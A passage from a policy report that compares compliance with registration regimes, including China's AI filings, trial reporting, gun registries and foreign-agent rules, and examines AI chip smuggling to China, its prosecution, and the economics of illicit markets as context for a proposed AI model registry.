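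Unfiled foreign models have also stayed in use. The middlemen described earlier sell Claude and other American models to Chinese customers, mostly without filing. The largest Claude reseller's roughly 50,000 transactions are few compared with 700 million users, although one transaction may supply a whole team of programmers. Some use of unfiled models is lawful, because a company that runs a model only for its own staff generally does not have to file. The filing rules seem to control what ordinary people find in an app store, but to have much less effect on what a determined programmer can buy.

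### Clinical-trial results

Drug companies used to leave many trials with poor results unpublished. In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of most trials of drugs and medical devices regulated by the FDA to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. The law set a maximum fine of $10,000 a day, since raised with inflation, for sponsors that ignore a formal notice.

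Many sponsors missed the deadline anyway. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites Charles Piller's 2020 investigation for *Science*, which found almost 55 per cent of a sample of trials in violation. Officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, had avoided punishing anyone. Cuéllar, who helped write the 2023 registry proposal, also co-wrote this more sceptical paper.

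A study in *The Lancet* the same month reached a similar result. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford downloaded the register and compared the date each trial finished with the date its results arrived. Of 4,209 trials with results due, sponsors had reported results for 64 per cent, including 41 per cent on time. Companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they employ compliance staff and expect to need the FDA's approval again. This method misses any trial that a sponsor never listed, so true compliance may be lower.

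Enforcement has since become slightly firmer. In April 2021 the FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance, to the biotechnology company Acceleron Pharma, and it has published only a handful of others. By the end of 2024 it had not fined anyone. The agency says sponsors usually file after receiving an informal warning letter, which suggests that many violations come from neglect rather than deliberate concealment. But it has sent few of these letters relative to the number of late trials. In 2022 federal auditors examined 72 NIH-funded trials and found that about half had not met the reporting rules, even though NIH could withhold money from researchers who broke them.

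Researchers have been much better at registering trials at the outset than at reporting their results. In 2005 the editors of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Between May and October that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714. The editors could not fine anyone, but researchers wanted to publish. Sponsors gain very little from posting results on a government website once the paper is in print.

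### Guns

People often cite American machine guns as proof that registration can work. The National Firearms Act of 1934 requires owners to register them, and possessing an unregistered one carries up to ten years in prison. After *Haynes*, Congress amended the Act and gave owners a month in late 1968 to register without penalty, and they registered tens of thousands of weapons.

The register held about 740,000 machine guns in 2021. Police forces, manufacturers and dealers have many of these, and private citizens can trade only around 175,000, because Congress closed the register to new civilian machine guns in 1986. Scarcity has pushed the price of a registered gun into the tens of thousands of dollars. An unregistered gun is contraband, and its owner cannot lawfully sell it or register it late. The federal government must also approve each transfer in advance. Collectors therefore have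 a strong financial reason to keep their paperwork in order, apart from the threat of prison.

This is weak evidence about people who never meant to buy from a dealer. Conversion devices, small parts that make an ordinary pistol fire automatically, legally count as machine guns themselves, and some people 3D-print them at home. Federal agents recovered 814 of them between 2012 and 2016 and 5,454 between 2017 and 2021. Prosecutors regularly charge people with possessing unregistered machine guns, although *Staples* requires proof that the owner knew the gun could fire automatically. Nobody knows how many unregistered machine guns there are, so the compliance rate is unknown. It is probably very high among collectors and close to zero among people who buy or make conversion devices.

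New York tried to register guns that people already owned. Its SAFE Act of January 2013 banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles that it classed as assault weapons, and gave existing owners until April 2014 to register theirs. Knowingly failing to do so was a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail. The state refused to release registration figures until a lawsuit forced it to disclose, in 2015, that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 guns.

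The firearms industry's trade association had estimated that New Yorkers owned about a million such guns, which would put compliance at around 4 per cent. The association opposed the law and had no list to count from. Some owners had also complied without registering, by selling their rifles outside the state or altering them so that the law no longer applied. But even if the estimate was three times too high, fewer than one gun in seven was registered. Owners gained little by registering, since they still couldn't sell the gun to another New Yorker, and they risked little by keeping an unregistered gun at home. Many county sheriffs publicly opposed the law, and prosecutions for failing to register seem to have been rare.

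Canada did far better with a similar problem. A 1995 law required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns by 2003, and when Parliament abolished the register in 2012, it listed about 7.1 million of them. Government surveys around 2000 had suggested that Canadians owned roughly eight million guns of all kinds. The true compliance rate was lower than the nearly 90 per cent these figures imply, because the register also included guns sold new after the surveys. Critics also thought many owners had hidden their guns from government pollsters, and put the true number of guns millions higher. Even on the critics' figures, a large share of Canadian owners registered.

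Fear of punishment poorly explains why Canadian gun owners registered. Knowingly possessing an unregistered gun could in theory bring ten years in prison, though a lighter offence covered a first lapse with an ordinary rifle. Several provinces refused to prosecute, and from 2006 the federal government granted owners an amnesty that it renewed until the register closed. But Canada did have a check whenever a gun changed hands. The buyer needed a licence and the registry had to record the transfer, so an owner who wanted to sell lawfully had to register first. Owners also needed a licence to buy ammunition. The government had promised a net cost of C$2 million, but in 2002 the Auditor General warned that the firearms programme would cost more than C$1 billion.

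### Foreign agents

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938, when it was worried about Nazi propaganda. Unless an exemption applies, people who lobby or run publicity campaigns in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign client must register with the Department of Justice, disclose their contracts and payments, and send the department copies of the material they distribute. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

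The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the department had brought only seven criminal cases under the Foreign Agents Registration Act between 1966 and 2015. The number of active registrants had fallen by more than half since the late 1980s, and most of the new registrations that the auditors checked were late. The fall was due partly to weak enforcement and partly to Congress's decision in 1995 to let many lobbyists for foreign companies register under a less demanding law instead.

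In October 2017 Special Counsel Robert Mueller charged Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, with offences that included failing to register as an agent of Ukraine. Manafort pleaded guilty the next year to a conspiracy that covered those violations. In January 2019 the law firm Skadden agreed to register late and hand over the $4.6 million it had earned from related work. New registrations rose sharply in these years even though the maximum sentence had not changed, and law firms began to sell advice on a statute that many of their clients had never considered.

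In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and to rely otherwise on civil enforcement. An appeals court had already weakened civil enforcement in 2024, when it held that the government could not sue to make the casino owner Steve Wynn register for work he had allegedly done for China in 2017, because any such work had ended. A law on AI models could avoid that result by requiring developers to disclose an unregistered model even after withdrawing it from sale.

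No one knows what share of foreign agents register, because there is no list of people who secretly work for foreign governments. The increase in registrations after 2017 is still good evidence that enforcement matters, although it came during intense news coverage of foreign influence. A spy would gain nothing by registering, and the people who did come forward presumably had reputations and law licences to protect.

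### Why compliance differs

The table sets the outcomes beside the features that seem most likely to explain them.

| Regime | What registration allows | Check at the point of sale | Punishment in practice | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI filings | Access to app stores and the public | App stores and platforms | Frequent removals, small fines | Unknown; large companies appear to comply |
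| Registering a trial | Publication in leading journals | Journal editors | None from the editors beyond refusal | Registrations up 73% in five months |
| Reporting trial results | Almost nothing | None | Warning letters; no fines by the end of 2024 | 41% on time |
| Machine guns | Lawful possession and resale of a valuable gun | Federal approval of every transfer | Prison | Unknown; probably high among collectors |
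| New York assault weapons | Keeping the gun lawfully, but not selling it in the state | None for guns already owned | Apparently rare | About 4%, on an industry estimate |
| Canadian long guns | Lawful sale | Licence and registry check | Rare, then an amnesty | Up to about 90%, on government figures |
| Foreign agents | Lawful work for the client | None | Seven criminal cases in 50 years, then a burst | Unknown |

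It helps if the people who must register are few and easy to find, but that was not enough for clinical trials. Trial sponsors are well-known institutions, usually already on the register, yet most results arrived late or not at all. Canada's government could not easily identify the country's millions of gun owners, but it registered far more of them than New York did. The clearest difference between the two gun laws is the check at the point of sale. That may explain the gap, but there are few cases to compare, and Canadians may also have trusted their government more.

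A frontier-model registry would have few models to track, because a threshold of 10^26 operations excludes nearly all AI models. Guha and colleagues worry that paperwork could overwhelm a registry, and note that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 120,000 of them in 2023. That is a serious objection to registering AI models in general, but less so to registering only those above the threshold. Companies with models above the threshold advertise them, use them to raise money and employ thousands of people who would notice a missing registration.

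The registry's design would determine whether it shared the other features. Under Hadfield's plan, a developer needs a valid registration to sell to businesses, and those businesses have to check it, much as a Canadian gun buyer had to involve the registry. New York's RAISE Act forbids a large developer to operate without a disclosure statement but gives its customers nothing to check. Its register will probably still be nearly complete, because few companies have to file and the form is short. If New York asked for information that developers wanted to hide, its position would be closer to the FDA's with late trial results, and compliance would depend heavily on whether the new enforcement unit brought cases.

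A complete register can also contain false statements. Guha and colleagues point out that officials may be unable to verify a developer's claims about its model without a detailed audit, and may lack the staff and legal power to carry one out. There is some evidence that registration by itself improves honesty, since research found that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Hadfield expects a similar benefit for AI, because a company that has to describe its models must first keep proper records of them. But hedge fund investors can also compare the reported returns with the money they get back, while a bank that rents a model has no comparable way to check how much data the developer used to train it.

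Open-weight models would be the hardest to register. A company that rents access to a model deals with its supplier every day, so there are many chances to check its registration. Someone who downloaded the weights last year is in much the same position as a New Yorker who bought a rifle before 2013. Each already has the model or rifle at home and can use it without involving anyone else.

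## AI chip smuggling and its prosecution

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for training and running AI models. These controls are probably the closest existing comparison for a ban on unregistered models, because well-known companies make the chips lawfully, demand is very high, and the law forbids only some sales. The controls have produced a black market large enough for researchers to estimate its size and for prosecutors to bring cases.

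The ban applies to exporters, and Chinese law does not enforce it. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that vendors inside China may lawfully resell restricted chips, and that public records show Chinese universities buying them. American prosecutors can therefore do little about sales within China. A model registry would be easier to enforce domestically, because most buyers would be subject to the same law as the sellers.

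### Chips that reach China legally

Many of the American AI chips in China were sold there legally. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing power and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, slowed the data links on its H100 and sold this version in China as the H800. The Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023 to cover the H800, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall under the new limits. Epoch AI cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them designed to stay within the limits. If a registry of AI models sets a compute threshold, some developers will probably stop training just below it.

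In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Two other Nvidia chips, the L20 and L2, are also just below the threshold, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, although their sales have been fairly small.

Exporters can also obtain licences for some chips above the threshold. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, subject to volume caps, customer checks and independent testing. The committee cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach leading Chinese AI companies.

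An H200 in a Chinese data centre may be a lawful import or a smuggled one, depending on whether its export was licensed. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would license sales of H200s to China. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) recounts that on the same day the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, a case in which a man had already pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. A sale is harder to present as a grave wrong when the government has just decided to license similar ones. A registration offence would have the same weakness, because selling a model could go from illegal to legal as soon as its developer filed a form.

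The amount of smuggling seems to depend on what buyers can get legally. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, testified to Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the H800 became illegal to export. Industry sources told him that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* found that traders had sold over $1 billion of restricted chips in three months. Demand for AI was also growing quickly over this period, so the tighter rules may explain only part of the increase.

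### How smugglers move the chips

The schemes in court papers are mostly ordinary trade fraud. A company with no real business buys the chips, claiming it will use them or sell them to a customer in a country that needs no licence. It ships them to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and another company forwards them to China or Hong Kong with false customs descriptions. One alleged front was Janford Realtor, a Florida company. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes smugglers who labelled shipments as tea or toys.

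Larger schemes may use a cloud company that actually runs data centres. The company has a plausible reason to order thousands of servers directly from the manufacturer, and can send some of them on to China. Such a scheme is harder to spot than a shell company with an empty office, because most of the company's business may be genuine.

The government has begun to restrict chip exports to the intermediate countries too. The Commerce Department said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would require licences, except for companies based in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That should make false destinations less useful to smugglers, but it also means more paperwork for honest buyers in those countries.

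Chinese companies can often avoid smuggling by renting chips abroad. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to train models on rented Nvidia servers and take the models home. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that current controls generally permit such rental, as long as the supplier respects restrictions on the customer and the use.

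Chinese companies may get more computing power by renting it from the cloud than from smuggled chips. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different chips in terms of H100s. Even the lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The House committee wants Congress to let the Commerce Department control remote access the way it controls exports.

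### How many chips smugglers have moved

The estimates below are uncertain by roughly a factor of five or more. CNAS counts chips, while the other two count H100-equivalents, so the table does not show a simple increase.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
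| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes: small shell companies that buy from resellers, and cloud companies that buy in bulk. It chose a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, then repeatedly drew values from those ranges by computer to produce a spread of totals. CNAS based the ranges on reported cases where it could, but calls the result an extrapolation, not a count. Its central estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

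CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warns that these figures are probably unreliable. Several traders may have been advertising the same chips, and none had to prove that they owned any.

Epoch AI blended two estimates of the trade to produce the figure in the table. For the export end, it added up the chips in indictments and news reports, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a central figure of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the Chinese end, it multiplied the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added something for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave about 700,000.

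The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they use several of the same news reports and the second borrows heavily from the CNAS model. The first depends on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling has come to light, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Epoch AI based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the evidence does not show whether the true rate is near the top or the bottom of the range.

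Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions. One is the Supermicro case, in which only one defendant has pleaded guilty. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that faces no charges. If Megaspeed could account for its chips, the list's total would shrink by about 40 per cent.

Trade records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it may also reflect differences in how countries record goods in transit. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of diverted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total. These shipments are good evidence that the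 route exists, but they confirm only a tiny fraction of the estimated trade.

### The American prosecutions

By November 2026, the government had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. These are probably the six cases in the table below, which involve 16 people and one company. The table describes allegations, except for the guilty pleas and the sentence.

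| Case and date announced | Goods | Charges | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars, in at least 21 shipments | Export-control violations | Two people charged; probably the source of a prison sentence of a year and a day in June 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Hundreds of Nvidia chips | Export-control conspiracy, smuggling, money laundering | Four people charged |
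| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Smuggling and unlawful export; conspiracy | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
| Supermicro servers, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers bought, of which at least $510 million allegedly reached China | Conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle and defraud the United States | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; one fugitive |
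| Thai front companies, March 2026 | 750 servers worth $170 million, which the defendants allegedly tried to order | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | Three people charged |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Export-control conspiracy, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | Arrested on 1 October |

Operation Gatekeeper produced what the local US Attorney called the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu owned Hao Global, a Texas company that had been inactive for about ten years. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that in October 2024 the company began buying Nvidia chips from a supplier in North Carolina, using the address of a vacant office. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, so it would have been hard for him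 to claim he didn't know this.

Much of the money came from China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes more than $50 million in wire transfers that funded the scheme. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. In May, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

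Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million of the chips had reached China, and the US Attorney said the investigation had stopped roughly $100 million more, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The authorities therefore seem to have stopped about two-thirds of the goods by value. Prosecutors charged a different man, Fanyue Gong, over the relabelling. A third, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped organise inspectors for the mislabelled chips and discussed giving the authorities a false story.

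The Supermicro case is much larger. The indictment charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that the $510 million in the table covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025.

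The alleged plot depended on deceiving inspectors. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them, while surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun then allegedly lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect. Epoch AI notes that the department had put shipments to the Southeast Asian company on hold long before the indictment, so officials were suspicious well before the case became public.

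Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy counts and obstruction of justice. His sentencing is scheduled for September 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang remains a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, which told reporters that the indictment had not affected its operations (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

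In the newest case, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, of using false papers to send servers through Malaysia and Singapore. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the three-count indictment in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The alleged sales took place mainly in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, so any chips that reached China may have been running there for two years before the arrest.

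The Megaspeed investigation could lead to the largest chip-smuggling case yet, but it may never result in charges. The Commerce Department's monitoring systems flagged the company in 2024. In June 2025, American officials inspected its premises with the Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Prosecutors have since sent subpoenas to Nvidia, which they regard as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*.

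Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases, which matters because American courts cannot easily reach brokers who stay in Asia. In February 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers that allegedly went to China. Prosecutors put the transactions at $390 million. In August 2026, Taiwan charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million.

### The agency that enforces the controls

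The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip rules along with many other export controls. When CNAS published its report in June 2025, the bureau had a budget of $191 million and spent about $55 million of it on enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three deals described in the press. The White House requested $313 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2026, and Congress approved about $235 million.

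The US Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees in the mid-2020s, and many of them processed licences or wrote rules. In 2023 a single export control officer was responsible for checking buyers across Southeast Asia. These figures understate the total effort, because the FBI and Homeland Security also investigate smuggling. But inspecting a warehouse in Malaysia requires someone who can travel there and recognise a working server.

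Companies do much of the checking on buyers. Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to certify how they will use them and to accept inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to make the sale. The House committee adds that the law caps civil fines for export violations at low amounts, which gives exporters little reason to check more carefully.

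Two of the proposed remedies would amount to a register of chips. CNAS suggests that companies notify the bureau whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer it to a new owner. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies. Either would let investigators look for missing records instead of waiting for a tip.

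### What the controls achieved

Prices are the best evidence that the controls have had some effect. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. In one reported deal, a broker sold servers worth about $50 million for $103 million. A Chinese company that pays double gets half as many chips for its money, so the controls reduce its computing power even if it finds a smuggler. The premium varies, though, and another broker sold $180 million of chips for $230 million, a markup of only 28 per cent.

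Reports conflict on whether advanced chips were scarce in China. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In 2025 a distributor told the *Financial Times* that the trade was "like a seafood market" with no shortage. Both had reasons to say so, since Liang was explaining his company's limits and the distributor wanted customers. CNAS cites a September 2024 report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage at that time.

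American officials say that DeepSeek itself later obtained restricted chips. The House committee cites reports that DeepSeek was developing a model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The controls evidently did not keep such chips from one of China's best-known AI companies, but several thousand is few by American standards. Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China is about what one American developer, xAI, had at the end of 2025.

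Quartz called the American policy debate "largely academic" because the black market was already thriving. The sums involved partly support that view. The larger cases on Epoch AI's list work out at roughly $15,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturers' prices, so 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $10 billion to $16 billion. If buyers paid 50 to 100 per cent extra, middlemen received roughly $5 billion to $16 billion more than they would have in an open market. Some of this covered shipping, bribes and lost goods, but even $5 billion is about 90 times what the bureau spent on enforcement in a year.

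But smugglers profited by charging Chinese buyers more, and the controls were partly meant to make computing power more expensive for Chinese developers. The controls would have mainly enriched smugglers if Chinese companies had still obtained nearly as many chips as they would have bought legally. That seems unlikely at double the price, although legally renting computing power abroad may have filled much of the gap.

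The effect of the prosecutions is less clear. Most of the restriction comes from Nvidia and other large companies refusing to sell openly to China, and they would probably obey the rule even if prosecutors never charged a broker. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The House committee concludes from the growing number of cases that deterrence is failing, and it wants heavier penalties. But the earliest case in the table dates from August 2025, so most of the growth in smuggling came before smugglers had seen anyone convicted. The rise in cases may also reflect better detection. Since the maximum sentence is already 20 years, the research on deterrence would favour spending on inspectors first.

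The cases may have affected companies more than smugglers. Although Super Micro was not a defendant, its shares lost a third of their value the day after the indictment, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Other manufacturers now have a strong reason to ask why a little-known customer in Southeast Asia wants thousands of servers.

### Why weights are harder to control than chips

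Investigators of chip smuggling can look for physical objects. Taiwan's alleged smugglers needed forklifts and shipping containers to move 74 servers. Megaspeed is suspected partly because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspections found equipment containing only about 86,000. Nobody can inventory model weights this way, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. The files for even a very large model fit on a portable drive, and the thief can send them over the internet without passing through customs.

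Partial enforcement also works better against smuggled chips than against leaked models, because models can be copied. Each smuggled chip adds only one chip to the buyer's supply, so stopping half of them halves the extra computing power. Stopping half the copies of a leaked model achieves very little, since anyone with a remaining copy can make more. For the same reason, smuggled chips keep a high price while leaked weights tend to become free, as Meta's did in 2023. Hao Global needed more than $50 million to buy its chips, and the payments left a trail, whereas someone who gives away a file may leave no financial trail.

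Chips also wear out and need repairs. Nvidia says it provides no support for restricted products (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). The lack of support raises the cost of running smuggled servers but may not stop anyone for long. The House committee describes Chinese factories that used second-hand parts and outside engineers to keep restricted chipmaking machines running and even upgrade them. Stolen model weights need no spare parts, but they lose value as developers release better models.

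CNAS suggests software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. The location of the computers that run a model can be verified, even though the file of weights has no fixed location. Controls on hardware could therefore help against large sellers of a stolen or unregistered model, but would do little about a person who runs a smaller model at home.

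## Illicit markets in nuclear technology, drug precursors and cyberattack services

Smuggled AI chips sell in China for up to twice the manufacturer's price. Economists who study the drug trade would expect this, because people who sell illegal goods charge extra for the risk. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman developed the idea in *Risks and Prices*, a 1986 article on American drug enforcement that treated enforcement as a kind of tax on sellers, which can make a product more expensive and harder to find even if the trade never stops. Enforcement against sellers of nuclear technology, drug ingredients and cyberattacks has had very different effects, partly because these goods differ in how easily others can replace the lost supply.

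### How enforcement acts as a tax

Police impose part of the tax by seizing goods. If police seize a third of all drugs, for example, sellers must ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches users, and customers pay for the lost half-kilogram (Caulkins and Reuter 2010, *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*).

The rest of the tax is compensation for the risk of prison. Suppose a dealer has a 50 per cent chance of going to prison and would not willingly serve the sentence for less than $500,000. The dealer needs another $250,000 in income to make the business worthwhile, and has to recover it from customers:

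extra price per unit = pC / q

where:

- p is the probability of punishment;
- C is the payment for which the dealer would accept the punishment;
- q is the number of units the dealer sells while running that risk.

If Becker's expected penalty is $250,000, a dealer who sells 1,000 units has to add $250 to the price of each to cover it, while one who sells 100,000 has to add only $2.50. This helps explain why street sellers as a group receive most of the money in the drug trade. Each risks prison over a few grams at a time, whereas an importer spreads the risk over many kilograms.

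Prohibition makes cocaine much more expensive. A courier company would carry a kilogram of a legal product from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but smuggling a kilogram of cocaine along the same route raised its price by about $13,500. Caulkins and Reuter estimated that compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 per cent of cocaine's retail price in 1990, and compensation for the risk of violence, mostly from other criminals, made up another 33 per cent. The wholesale price in Colombia accounted for only 1 per cent.

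Buyers also spend time searching for a seller who is still in business and is neither a fraudster nor a police officer. Sellers who cannot advertise lose customers who would have paid their price. The total effect of enforcement on use depends on how strongly buyers respond to higher prices and longer searches. If they hardly respond, enforcement can increase sellers' total revenue.

### When the tax is large or small

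A ban with modest enforcement seems to create most of the extra cost, and tougher enforcement has often added very little. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. They suggest several possible reasons, including that dealers misjudge their risks and that older, less violent dealers need less compensation for physical danger. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, likewise found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices further, although they had few studies to review and all had serious problems.

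Enforcement should have more effect on a small or new market, because buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other and each arrest removes a larger share of the supply. If the market grows tenfold while the police budget grows fivefold, the risk per sale falls by half. Caulkins and Reuter therefore argue that keeping a small market small is much easier than shrinking a large one. They cite an account of the American LSD supply drying up around 2001 after the authorities imprisoned a few key producers. But they admit that the general claim has almost no direct evidence, because nobody can observe the markets that enforcement prevented.

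The effect of enforcement also depends on where in the supply chain the authorities act. Suppose a kilogram of heroin costs $50,000 at the border and $500,000 on the street, and better border checks raise the import price to $75,000. If dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5 per cent. If their other costs rise in proportion to the drug's value, for example because a more expensive drug attracts more theft, the street price rises by 50 per cent. Economists have found some support for both patterns.

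Enforcement can add much less to the price of illicit software. The risk of arrest for selling copies of a file is much the same with 100,000 customers as with 1,000, or at least not a hundred times higher, and each new copy costs almost nothing to make. The seller can therefore spread the risk over so many copies that the extra price of each is tiny. Enforcement can still make buyers spend longer finding a seller, and raise the price of anything the seller has to keep supplying, such as computing power.

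### The A. Q. Khan network

Gas centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He copied centrifuge designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers, then returned to Pakistan in 1975 and built its enrichment programme. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

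Khan first used his foreign contacts to buy equipment for Pakistan, and later used many of the same people to sell nuclear technology. In 1987 members of his network met Iranian officials in Dubai and offered them centrifuge drawings and parts. Iran bought some then and more in the mid-1990s. Pervez Musharraf wrote while president of Pakistan that Khan had also sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

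Libya was the most ambitious customer. From 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200, then ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. The network also gave it drawings of a nuclear warhead. By common estimates, Libya paid around $100 million.

Libya was buying a nearly complete enrichment plant, with training and technical help. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organised much of the work. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts with the help of Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer. Workshops in Turkey supplied electrical equipment, and a South African company built the pipework to feed gas into the centrifuges. The Malaysian company said it had not known what the parts were for, and such denials were plausible because the order was split between countries.

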